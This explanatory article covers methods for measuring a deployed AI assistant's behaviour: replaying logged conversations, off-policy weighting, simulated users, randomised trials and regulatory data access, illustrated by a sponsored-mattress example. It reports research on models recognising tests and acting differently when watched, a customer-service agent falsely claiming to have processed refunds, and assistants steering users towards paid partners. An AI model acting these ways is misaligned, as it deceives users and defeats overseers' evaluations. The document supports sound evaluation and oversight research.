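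In OpenAI's data, the set-up caused the worst errors. With a perfect set-up, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was sampling replies with different software from the live product's, and they have since fixed this. This is encouraging, because a company can fix its software more easily than it can predict what users will ask next month. But the paper reports no new ChatGPT forecasts from the repaired set-up, so the expected improvement is unconfirmed.

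Before a release, a developer can check its replay set-up by running the old model on that model's own recorded conversations. If $r(Y \to Y)$ is far from $r(Y)$, the forecast for the new model is probably wrong in the same way.

### Standing in for the tools

Replays are hardest to get right when the assistant uses tools. Replaying a mattress question from last Tuesday requires that day's prices, and the Larkfield may have sold out since then. If the assistant can place orders, a careless replay might place a real one.

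OpenAI addressed this by having a second model simulate the tools. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the simulator the original conversation so that it could return the original result when a request was repeated. They also gave it a copy of the code from that time, a database of other tool requests and results, and read-only access to network services.

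GPT-5.4 then saw one real and one simulated ending to the same task, in random order, and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this extra material and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is a good result, but GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the judge, and the researchers had spent eight rounds improving the instructions for each role. A different judge might do better. GPT-5.4's replays of its own tasks provide more useful evidence, because its rates of misbehaviour in them matched the real ones "just about, within error bars", according to OpenAI.

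Simulating tools can make a replay underestimate commercial influence. If the company deletes the partner line, the assistant may look up shops that it ignored before, and the logs contain no prices from those shops. A simulator that answers "no result" would push the assistant back towards the partner even without the line. The company could avoid this by saving the whole catalogue each day.

### Whether the model can tell

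A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, which would make the test misleading. Replays should be hard to recognise because a real person wrote the user's messages. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2. They had a separate copy of the model read each conversation and label it as real use or a test. They also searched the model's private reasoning for statements that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), and for any reasoning about how it was being overseen.

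| Measure | Real conversations | Replays | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector labels it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasoning considers oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The conventional tests ranged from mathematics problems to scenarios that tempt a model to scheme. The detector spotted most of them easily, largely from exam-style questions and requests for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mislabelled as tests were mostly people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Its figures for replays and real use were similar, so this detector could not tell the two apart.

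Newer models may be better at recognising when they are being evaluated. According to Transformer, GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated in its reasoning much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access, concluded that this made its tests much less informative. Developers should repeat the comparison for each model rather than rely on GPT-5.2's figures.

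Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) put a note before each request telling four open-weight models that the conversation was a scored safety test. Across six languages, the models refused harmful requests 13.8 percentage points more often than without the note, and harmless ones 3.9 points more often. But such a note is a stronger cue than a model's own suspicion. Garg and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, which found that awareness stated in a model's reasoning had little effect on its behaviour. Neither study was about sponsorship. If a model that suspects a test recommends the Larkfield less eagerly, laboratory tests will underestimate the effect of partner lines.

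### Making invented tests more realistic

Replay can't cover a situation that no user has been in, so evaluators still need to invent some conversations. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to make invented conversations harder to recognise as tests. They started from Petri, a tool in which one model tests another by playing the user and simulating the tools. In their version, the testing model drafts four moves at each turn. A copy of the tested model criticises the drafts, which go through two rounds of revision, and then chooses the one that looks most like real use.

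Each tested model was shown a finished test alongside a real conversation and asked which looked more realistic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the test 26% of the time, up from 10% with ordinary Petri. The figure rose from 14% to 23% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8, and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. A model that could not tell the difference would choose the test 50% of the time, so all four could still usually pick it out.

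A second technique was to run coding tests inside real agent software, such as Claude Code, so that the system prompt and tool descriptions matched those in actual use. This raised the rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but the rate was no higher than 3% for any of the four newer models.

The more realistic tests also followed their assigned scenarios less closely, and concerning behaviour became more common in three models and less common in GPT-5.5. Subtler harmful requests had replaced blunt ones, and Sonnet 4.6, which had refused the obvious requests, more often went along with harm that was part of routine work. Similarly, a sponsorship instruction among fifty ordinary rules about refunds and delivery might have a different effect from the one in Wu and colleagues' short system prompt.

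### Replaying public conversations

To see whether outsiders could use the method, OpenAI also tried it on WildChat, the public collection described earlier. Williams and colleagues had three models each write a new final reply to 100,000 of its conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real use. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent ChatGPT conversations. They were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave more often, compared with 50% for guessing.

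These averages cover a wide range. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study with five models, reports that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate (1.04 orders of magnitude). For six behaviours that mostly arise when models use tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. This is understandable, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

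An outsider would probably do somewhat worse than these figures suggest. Sheahan and Carroll generated the replies with OpenAI's full production safety system in place, which an outsider using the API might not have. Outsiders also can't normally see a model's private reasoning. When the graders couldn't see it, the average error for the dishonest and related behaviours rose from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, and the error for concealed uncertainty rose much more.

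For studying commercial influence, WildChat is most useful as a source of realistic requests. A researcher can select the shopping questions, write a system prompt that includes a line about a commercial partner, and compare the answers with and without that line. The system prompt is still invented, but the wording of the requests comes from real users.

### Keeping the model and removing one influence

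To measure the partner line's effect, the company deletes the line and keeps the model the same. It should generate new replies both with and without the line. If it compared new replies without the line to the recorded replies with it, it couldn't separate the line's effect from faults in the replay set-up. For example, a missing price tool might make the assistant recommend the Larkfield less often in every replay. When both sets of replies come from the same set-up, faults that affect them equally cancel out.

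For each of $n$ requests, let $y_i$ be 1 if the reply recommends the Larkfield and 0 if it doesn't. The estimated effect is

$$\hat\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i^{\text{with}} - y_i^{\text{without}}\right)$$

Suppose the company replays 2,000 mattress requests, each with and without the line. In 260 pairs only the reply with the line recommends the Larkfield, and in 60 only the reply without it does. The effect is $(260 - 60)/2000$, or 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of 1.7 points. If the requests are a random sample of the real ones, the company needn't weight the result by how common each type of request is, as it would with a laboratory result.

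The same method works for other influences, provided that the company has kept the right records.

| What the company changes | What the comparison estimates | Records it needs besides the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the partner line | The line's effect on the next reply, with the rest of the system prompt in place | The system prompt in use that day; retrieved pages; tool results |
| Removes the user's memory | How the reply differs from one to a new user who typed the same words | The exact memory text the model received; what else that memory influenced, such as search results |
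| Removes an ad from the model's input | The effect of the model reading that ad | The ad's text and position; a log of the model's full input |
| Replaces the model | The combined effect of all the differences between the two models | Everything the old model received; access to both models |

All four also require the exact model version and sampling settings. Without these, the company may be measuring the effect of the partner line on a system it no longer runs.

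To test the effect of memory, the company has to start from the memory text used on the day of the conversation, because today's stored memory may include things the user said later. To find out whether the assistant recommends more expensive mattresses to richer people, the company should change only the details about money, since deleting the whole memory would also remove other relevant facts, such as the user's small bedroom. If memory also helped choose the retrieved pages, the company has to run the search again, or part of memory's effect will remain in both versions.

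Removing an ad can leave a conversation that makes no sense. A user who presses "Ask ChatGPT" on a mattress ad may type "is this a good deal?", and without the ad the model can't know what she means. OpenAI could instead replace the ad with a similar one for another brand and check whether the answers shift to favour whichever brand is advertised. If the ad never enters the model's input, there is nothing to remove, and the log of the full input is evidence that the ad was absent. A commercial preference learned in training would not appear in that log and would remain in both versions of a replay.

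Replay can also supply the two combinations of sponsorship note and comparison table that were missing from the operator's records in the earlier example. The operator could replay each request four times, with only the note, with only the sentence asking for a table, with both, and with neither, and so estimate the interaction directly.

Later replies are harder to interpret than first replies. If the assistant praised the Larkfield in its first reply because of the partner line, the prefix for the fourth reply includes that praise. Deleting the line before regenerating the fourth reply measures only the line's remaining effect, after three replies written under its influence. A replay also can't show what the user would have written after a different answer.

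OpenAI's study offers little direct evidence on how accurate such replays would be. Williams and colleagues excluded API traffic and ChatGPT Enterprise from their forecasts, and most companies that build their own assistants on OpenAI's models use the API. They also left out Temporary Chats and conversations with attachments, and none of their 20 behaviours involved favouring a sponsor. The difference between two replays may be more accurate than a forecast of a rate, because errors common to both replays cancel out, but they didn't test this. The price-comparison company could test it by running the replay first and then deleting the line for a random half of its users. If the replay gives 10 points and the live test gives 4, the company should trust the live test and look for the fault in the replay.

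### What operators do with replays

Some operators routinely replay conversations. Fin, which makes an AI customer-service agent of the same name, tests changes by running a few thousand past conversations through both the current version and the changed one. Changes that pass then go to an A/B test. In 2024, a grader found that giving the agent the full conversation instead of a summary, which had looked like an obvious improvement, led it to make more unfounded claims, such as telling customers it had processed a refund when it could not. Fin blocked the change and spent about two months fixing it.

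Asking an AI the same question twice can produce two different answers, as Fin warns in its own post. Fin therefore goes too far when it says that, because both versions get the same inputs, "any difference in output was caused by" the change.

Suppose the price-comparison company replays its 2,000 mattress requests twice, keeping the partner line both times, and in 240 pairs only one of the two replies recommends the Larkfield, with 120 going each way. Nothing changed, so all 240 differences are due to chance. When the company deletes the line in one run, 320 pairs differ. Someone who reads one of those 320 pairs can't tell whether the line caused the difference. She can attribute the average difference of 10 points to the line, because chance doesn't favour either version. To learn about one customer's request, she would have to generate each version many times.

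The grader is another source of differences. Fin reports that some verdicts change when the same model grades the same answer twice. The inputs may also differ if the agent looks something up during the replay and the page has changed between runs. The post doesn't explain how Fin deals with this. Its claim is reasonable for the average difference over thousands of conversations, if the lookups return the same results and the grader treats both versions alike. The post recommends relying on averages and paired comparisons.

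A grader can also be consistent and still reward the wrong thing. *Delta evaluation*, by Gurgu and Messikh at Ada, another company with a customer-facing agent, describes a replay system in which a model decides which of two replies is better. Given one reply that asked a necessary question and another that gave up, the model chose the second because its instructions rewarded sounding confident. Gurgu and Messikh calibrate their grader to "product and business intent", which makes sense for improving a product. But if an operator that earns commissions did the same, its grader could count a pushier recommendation as an improvement. To detect commercial influence, it is safer to count specific things, such as how often replies name a particular brand or give the price.

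### Failures too rare to appear

Replay finds only what happens in the conversations that the company replays. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in a million is

$$1 - \left(1 - 10^{-7}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 9.5\%$$

Finding no failures in a million conversations would therefore be very weak evidence that the failure doesn't exist. The company would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Sheahan and Carroll calculate that with 100,000 conversations, the number in the WildChat replay, a failure has to occur about 3 times in 100,000 for the same chance of seeing it. Measuring how often a failure occurs requires more than one case, and OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

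The company can find more failures in the same number of conversations if it knows which ones to sample. Suppose the failure occurs only in the 1% of conversations where a user mentions a medical condition, at a rate of 1 in 100,000. A million of these conversations would contain about 10 failures, and the company would multiply their rate by 0.01 to get the rate for all conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest such targeted sampling as a future improvement. It works only if the company guesses correctly where the failure occurs. In this example, the company would also need 100 million recorded conversations to find a million that mention a medical condition.

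Replaying more recorded conversations doesn't reveal failures that depend on something new. If the company lets its assistant start placing orders next month, last month's conversations contain no orders to replay. The company would have to invent conversations that include orders, or start by offering the feature to a few users.

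## When a different answer would have changed the conversation

A replay changes the assistant's answer but leaves the user's next message as it was. Suppose that in a logged conversation, the shopping assistant had the partner line in its system prompt and recommended the Larkfield. The user asked whether it came in a king size, the assistant said it did, and she asked where to buy it. The company then deletes the line and replays the conversation from the beginning. This time the assistant suggests trying an $80 mattress topper first. The log doesn't contain the user's reaction to that suggestion because she never saw it.

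The company could insert the new answer and keep her recorded messages, but then she would respond to advice about toppers by asking about king sizes. Or it could keep the old first answer and regenerate only the later ones, but that would measure only the line's effect on those later answers. By the third turn she is asking where to buy a Larkfield, and almost any assistant would tell her, with or without the line. Without it, though, she might have bought a topper and never asked.

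The same fault can make a better system look worse. A blog post, *Shadow Replay Punishes the Model That Would Have Changed the Conversation*, describes a team that tested a new model by replaying recorded conversations. The users' later messages all responded to the old model, and the new model won only 47% of comparisons with it. Nobody can check the anecdote, but the mechanism is plausible. If the new model asks a useful question, the user's next recorded message won't answer it, and a grader may blame the model.

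### Influences that build up

The error is small when one answer settles the matter, but larger for repeated nudges, growing dependence or a gradual narrowing of options, because these work by changing what the user does next. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) call an effect longitudinal if it gets stronger, or only appears, as people keep using a system. They argue that persuasion spread over many sessions is harder to detect than manipulation within a single session.

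Suppose half of users check another shop before buying, and each conversation with the assistant makes a user 2% less likely to do so. A test of single conversations would need about 39,000 conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop from 50% to 49%. After 20 conversations, a user is a third less likely to check another shop ($0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$). She has probably also stopped mentioning other shops, so her later requests look as if she had always wanted only the partner's products. Evaluators who start a replay from those requests would mistake the result of the assistant's influence for her own preference.

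### Using what the old system happened to do

Off-policy evaluation uses real reactions to an old system to estimate how a new one would perform, so the evaluator doesn't have to invent the user's reaction. A policy here is a rule for choosing an action in a given context. In the mattress example, the context is the user's request, the action is the mattress the assistant recommends, and the reward is whatever the company wants to measure, such as whether the user is happy with her mattress a month later. The log contains the reward only for the mattress the assistant recommended.

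*Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes a simple way to evaluate a new rule for choosing the highlighted article on Yahoo's front page. For some visitors, the site chose the article at random from about 20. The researchers kept only the visits where the new rule would have picked the article that the visitor saw. The click rate among those visits estimates the click rate under the new rule. The researchers called this replay, but it generates nothing new, unlike the replays of conversations described earlier.

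The method needs randomised logs. If Yahoo had shown sports stories mainly to sports fans, the visits kept for a rule that shows everyone sports would have come mostly from fans, and the estimate would have been too high. With a uniformly random choice among $K$ articles, every visit has the same $1/K$ chance of matching the new rule, so the kept visits are a fair sample. But the visits that don't match are discarded, so only about 2 million of the 40 million recorded visits were usable for any one rule.

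Li and colleagues compared their estimates with the click rates of visitors whom the site had served under the rule during the same ten days, and the two were very close. Visitors served by the rule often saw the same article repeatedly, which may have made them less likely to click, while the random group saw a mixture. Before making the comparison, the researchers therefore counted consecutive views of an article as one. An earlier choice had probably changed how people reacted to a later one, as it does in a conversation, but here a simple change in counting was enough to correct for it.

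#### Two mattresses

Importance weighting uses all the conversations, like the weighting of logs described earlier, but its weights compare the old and new systems:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid x_i)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward in conversation $i$, and the weight $w_i$ is the new system's probability of choosing the recorded action $a_i$ in context $x_i$, divided by the old system's.

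Suppose the old assistant recommends the Larkfield to two-thirds of users at random and the Norwood, another invented brand, to the rest. The new one would do the reverse. In 3,000 conversations, 2,000 people got the Larkfield and half were happy a month later, while 1,000 got the Norwood and 65% were happy. Each Larkfield conversation has a weight of $\frac{1/3}{2/3} = 0.5$ and each Norwood conversation a weight of 2. The estimate for the new assistant is

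$$\frac{0.5 \times 1{,}000 + 2 \times 650}{3{,}000} = 60\%$$

compared with 55% under the old one.

The company could instead predict the reward for each mattress and average the predictions over the new assistant's choices, which is known as the direct method. The result is only as good as the predictions, whereas weighting depends on knowing the old probabilities. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combined the two. With $\hat r(x,a)$ for the predicted reward and $\hat g(x)$ for its average over the new system's choices, the doubly robust estimator is

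$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat g(x_i) + w_i\big(r_i - \hat r(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

It starts from the prediction and corrects it using the recorded outcomes. Suppose the company wrongly predicts that 80% of people would be happy with the Norwood, or wrongly believes that the old assistant chose each mattress half the time.

| What the company gets wrong | Direct method | Weighting | Doubly robust |
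|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| The prediction for the Norwood | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| The old probabilities | 60% | 51% | 60% |
| Both | 70% | 51% | 63% |

The combined, or doubly robust, estimate is right if either of its components is right. When both are wrong, its bias depends on the product of their errors, so the bias is very small if both errors are small. Dudík and colleagues tested the estimators on nine public datasets where they knew the right answer. The direct method had by far the largest bias, and the doubly robust estimates varied less than those from weighting alone.

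All of this assumes that the old choice was random once the context is known. The assistant's sampling already provides some randomness, and the company can send the old system the same input 200 times and count how often it names each mattress. But, as with any weighting of logs, the weights will be wrong if the context leaves out something that influenced the choice, such as the user's stored memory.

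### Why free text breaks the weights

The old system must have had some chance of taking every action that the new one might take in the same context. Statisticians call this the overlap condition. If the old assistant never suggested a topper, no weighting of its logs can show how people react to that suggestion. The average weight can help detect this problem, because it should be about 1. If the new assistant suggests a topper to 30% of users and the old one never did, the average will be about 0.7.

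With two mattresses, overlap is easy to arrange. With free text, the action is the whole reply, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of perhaps 200 tokens. Two assistants may both recommend the Norwood in words that the other would hardly ever use, so most weights are close to zero and a few are enormous. The effective sample size measures the damage:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

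This is roughly the number of equally weighted conversations that would give the same precision. In the example with two mattresses, it is 2,000 out of 3,000.

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested weighting on replies to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. The effective sample could fall below 1% of the replies. Even for an exact copy of the old system, where every weight should be 1, it was only 26%, because the recalculated token probabilities were unreliable. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample above 80%, but the method still ranked pairs of systems correctly only 47% of the time, about the same as guessing. For systems that differed meaningfully from the old one, only 19–49% of the logged replies were the kind the new system would typically write, and smoothing can't add more of them.

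Generating fresh replies and scoring them with a calibrated grader ranked 94% of pairs correctly. The study used GPT-5's scores as the truth, so it doesn't show how well either method predicts people's opinions. Fresh replies are the better choice for questions about the reply itself, such as whether it names the Larkfield. The company still needs somebody's reaction to learn what the user would have done next.

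Describing actions more coarsely can restore overlap. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) treats each of a health coach's turns as a choice of tool and style, ignoring the exact words. It also caps the weights at 50, which reduces the influence of the few conversations with the largest weights but introduces some bias. A shopping company could record only which mattress the assistant names first. This assumes that all replies with the same label affect users in the same way, but a neutral mention of the Larkfield may affect them differently from a hard sell.

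#### Ten turns

Over a conversation of $T$ turns, the weights multiply:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

where $h_t$ is everything in the conversation before the assistant's turn $t$. In the mattress example, the mean squared weight is 1.5 ($\frac{2}{3} \times 0.5^2 + \frac{1}{3} \times 2^2$). If each turn involves a similar choice and the turns are independent, the mean squared weight after ten turns is $1.5^{10} \approx 57.7$. A log of 100,000 conversations is then worth about 1,700. After 20 turns it is worth about 30.

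This calculation uses only two actions per turn and two systems that overlap well. It isn't feasible for months of conversations with one person. The health-coaching study evaluates turns one at a time and doesn't claim an unbiased estimate of the long-term result.

Newer methods try to avoid these weights. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) trains a model on the logs to simulate what would happen under the new system. The estimate's accuracy then depends on the simulation's accuracy, which is hardest to check where the new system does something the old one never did.

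### Simulated users

Researchers usually simulate a conversation by having a language model play the user. They give the model a goal and some facts in a prompt, such as an $800 budget and a sore back, and it writes the user's messages while the assistant responds. Some researchers instead fine-tune a model on messages that real people wrote. The company could run the same simulated user with and without the partner line, letting each conversation develop from the assistant's replies. The difference between the conversations is meaningful only if the simulated user reacts as a real one would.

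*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks, using the same assistant throughout. On an index that combines conversational behaviour, task success and ratings of the assistant, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100. People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared them with one another. The simulators were too cooperative. GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and wrote short messages 1% of the time, compared with 29% for people. The assistant completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

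The four fine-tuned simulators in the study still differed from the human users, and one sometimes introduced itself as a customer-service agent. Describing the known differences in GPT-5 mini's prompt made some features more humanlike but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6. The human participants were playing assigned roles, so their results may also differ from those of customers with their own money at stake.

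Results can depend on which model plays the user. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), the same assistant completed 67.0% of retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. The researchers also had people in four countries attempt 18 tasks, chosen so that the average success rate with simulated users was 50%. The assistant succeeded 50.6% of the time with white American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Testing only with simulated users would have missed the assistant's lower success rate with the second group.

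They report that simulation underestimated success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderate ones. Part of that pattern may be chance, because they defined each task's difficulty by only five simulated runs. A task that failed in all five will often have a higher success rate in new runs, whether a person or a simulator plays the customer.

#### Matching the reaction as well as the style

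A simulator can write like a person and still be useless for measuring an influence. *TRACER* (2026) reports that people comparing a real dialogue with one from a specially trained simulator picked the real one only 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing, but identified general-purpose models in over 98% of cases. This shows that the simulator's text is realistic, but an evaluator also needs to know whether the simulated user behaves differently when the assistant does.

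*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Xindi Huang, 2026) compared real and simulated users on WildChat conversations in which the assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. A simulator that used OpenAI's gpt-6-luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. That rate is too high overall, but the more serious fault is that it did not change with the assistant's attitude to the user's belief.

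Whether the assistant was right did make a difference. The simulator disputed 16% of endorsements that a grader judged correct and 58% of those it judged incorrect, while real users disputed 7% and 12%. If commercial influence leads the assistant to claim falsely that the Larkfield cures back pain, the simulator would probably object, whereas many real users would accept the claim and buy the mattress, so the simulation would underestimate the harm.

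Two Claude models' reactions to challenges and endorsements differed about as much as real users' reactions did, but the models pushed back far too often in both cases. Huang's evidence is limited because the stances in the conversations weren't random, models did the labelling, and one of two alternative graders found almost no difference between gpt-6-luna and real users. Still, the evidence supports checking each simulator on the specific reaction under study.

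Longer simulations add further problems. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) notes that research on simulated people commonly assumes that simulation quality stays constant from turn to turn. In *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), simulated students consult a chatbot for 50 days, and "AI dependence" is a number that the program updates. The result follows from the program's rules, so it isn't evidence that real students would become dependent.

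### OpenAI's remark about several turns

OpenAI's preliminary finding was that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve its forecasts. This is believable because Williams and colleagues were mostly forecasting faults that show up in a single reply, such as invented facts. Their prefixes also included the later turns of real conversations, so the forecasts already covered long conversations. Successive GPT-5 models are also probably similar enough that users' messages to one are a good approximation of their messages to the next.

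This may not hold for slow effects such as dependence, which is a change in the person and may take weeks of separate conversations to develop. The paper also gives no details of the experiments, so the lack of improvement could mean either that later turns didn't matter or that the simulation was too poor to capture their effects.

### Randomising a little in real use

Researchers can measure slow effects directly by assigning people to different assistants and following them over time. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), whose title gives its conclusion, assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering, challenging or neutral AI or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a four-week trial that found no significant effects of the chatbot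 versions it assigned. People in that trial who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have used it more.

Mitchell and colleagues point out that participants drop out of such trials, that people who know researchers are reading their conversations may behave differently, and that volunteers may not be typical. Randomising a small part of the live product largely avoids these problems. The shopping company could choose at random between two suitable mattresses for 2% of users and record the probabilities it used. With 100,000 mattress requests a month, that would give 2,000 randomised recommendations, enough to measure the difference in users' happiness with the two mattresses to within about 4 points. The log would satisfy the overlap condition for any new rule that chooses between those two.

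Randomising recommendations can leave some users worse off. If the assistant would otherwise have recommended the Norwood to everyone, 1,000 people a month get the Larkfield instead. At the rates in the example, about 150 fewer of them end up happy with their mattress. The company should therefore randomise only among products it would be willing to recommend anyway, and stop once the answer is clear. Li and colleagues warned that a fully random choice may be too much to ask when it affects users' satisfaction, and noted that unequal probabilities also work but use the data less efficiently.

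For slow effects, the company should randomise each account once and leave it in its group for months, as in a long A/B test. The weight then comes from a single random choice, so it doesn't grow with the number of turns. Removing the partner line for a random 1% of accounts would expose nobody to more commercial pressure than usual, and the main cost would be lost commissions. The company also has to follow up people who stop using the assistant, because if the line drives annoyed customers away, those who remain will look contented.

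Consent is harder to settle than cost. Williams and colleagues used conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, but agreeing to have a conversation studied doesn't mean agreeing to have the advice in it varied. A company could tell all its users that it varies a small share of recommendations at random, explain why, and let them opt out. The results would describe only the people who stayed in. For conversations about debt or illness, where a worse answer can do lasting harm, the company should ask for explicit agreement first, even though fewer people will take part.

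## What better access adds, and how to combine partial evidence

The price-comparison company can replay conversations and randomise accounts because it controls the shopping assistant and keeps its records. With the same records, an outside evaluator could separate influences that look identical in the answers, without relying on the company's account of the result. Qiu and Mei argue that outsiders should be able to detect a commercial intervention, trace it to a part of the system, estimate what would have happened without it, and contest it, for example by opting out, but no single record is enough for all of this.

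### Which records to ask for

| Record | Question it helps to answer | Privacy or secrecy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dated system prompts | Did the operator tell the assistant to favour a partner, and from what day? | Little personal data, but rivals could copy the prompt and users could look for ways around its safety rules |
| Dated model versions and settings | Did the behaviour change when the model did? | Low for names and dates, high for the weights |
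| Ad and ranking logs | Which ads competed for a place, and did payment change the order of products? | Bids are trade secrets, and the ads a user gets can reveal her interests |
| Experiment assignments | What did a change do to the users who got it at random? | Low if codes replace account names, though the list may reveal unreleased features |
| Retrieved pages and tool results | Did the assistant favour the Larkfield because its sources did? | Searches can reveal illness or debt, and suppliers may own the catalogue data |
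| Training data and rewards | Did training favour certain products, or long conversations? | Among a developer's most valuable secrets, and may include users' conversations |

The records are much more useful if each entry has a conversation ID and a timestamp, because the evaluator can then match them. Without these, even accurate lists of ads and answers may not show which came first.

She should also ask for the ads that were considered but not shown. If the Larkfield's ad was narrowly selected in one conversation and narrowly missed selection in another, the two users are probably much alike. Comparing the answers they received is fairer than comparing everyone who saw an ad with everyone who didn't.

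Experiment assignments probably offer the most evidence relative to the data they expose. If OpenAI keeps ads off a random share of accounts, an evaluator needs only each account's group and a count of how often its answers recommended an advertiser. OpenAI could release the totals without releasing any conversations. To avoid relying on OpenAI's count, the evaluator could write the counting code and check the results on a random sample of conversations in a secure room.

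### Access under European law

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the act. *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply, so at the end of 2026 researchers have been promised access to ChatGPT's data but don't yet have it.

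*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that vetted researchers will be able to request internal data to study systemic risks, the Digital Services Act's term for large-scale harms such as those to elections, health or minors. Other researchers will have a right only to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, which is probably of little use here because most conversations are private. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI Overviews take clicks away from news sites.

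It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the new rules cover. The Commission calls it a hybrid service, and the 159.1 million monthly EU users that OpenAI reported are users of its search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine think ordinary chat could count as a "related system", but they don't consider this settled. If it doesn't count, a researcher might get data on mattress questions that triggered a web search but not on those answered without one. She would also have to argue that biased recommendations are a systemic risk, and could cite consumer protection, which is on the DSA's list of fundamental rights.

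OpenAI will also have to publish an archive of its ads. But as Solarova and colleagues point out, the DSA's definition of an advertisement covers only content that someone pays the platform to promote. The archive could therefore leave out OpenAI's free business agents, any favouring of its own products, and web pages that sellers write to steer the model. The archive also wouldn't contain the answers that appeared above the ads.

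The duties also include yearly outside audits. Other companies published this year's reports in late 2026, and *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) warns that the reports don't establish whether the companies keep users safe. But auditors sometimes reject a company's reasoning, as FTI Consulting did when it rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

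Separately, the Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act since August 2026. It can demand a developer's documentation and evaluate the model through an API or its source code. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* notes that the duties under the two laws don't fit together neatly. The AI Act powers could help the Commission find out how OpenAI trains its models, but they are poorly suited to obtaining the commission table of a shop that rents a model, and they give outside researchers no right to the data.

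### What the companies promised and what they have given

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Both companies have since let evaluators in to study the safety of their models, but not to study advertising.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had begun receiving this access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings. The same article says that customer data remains off limits, whereas CNA's *Anthropic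 grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* mentions customer data only as something Anthropic can redact from METR's reports. The difference matters for studying a deployed assistant because users' conversations are customer data.

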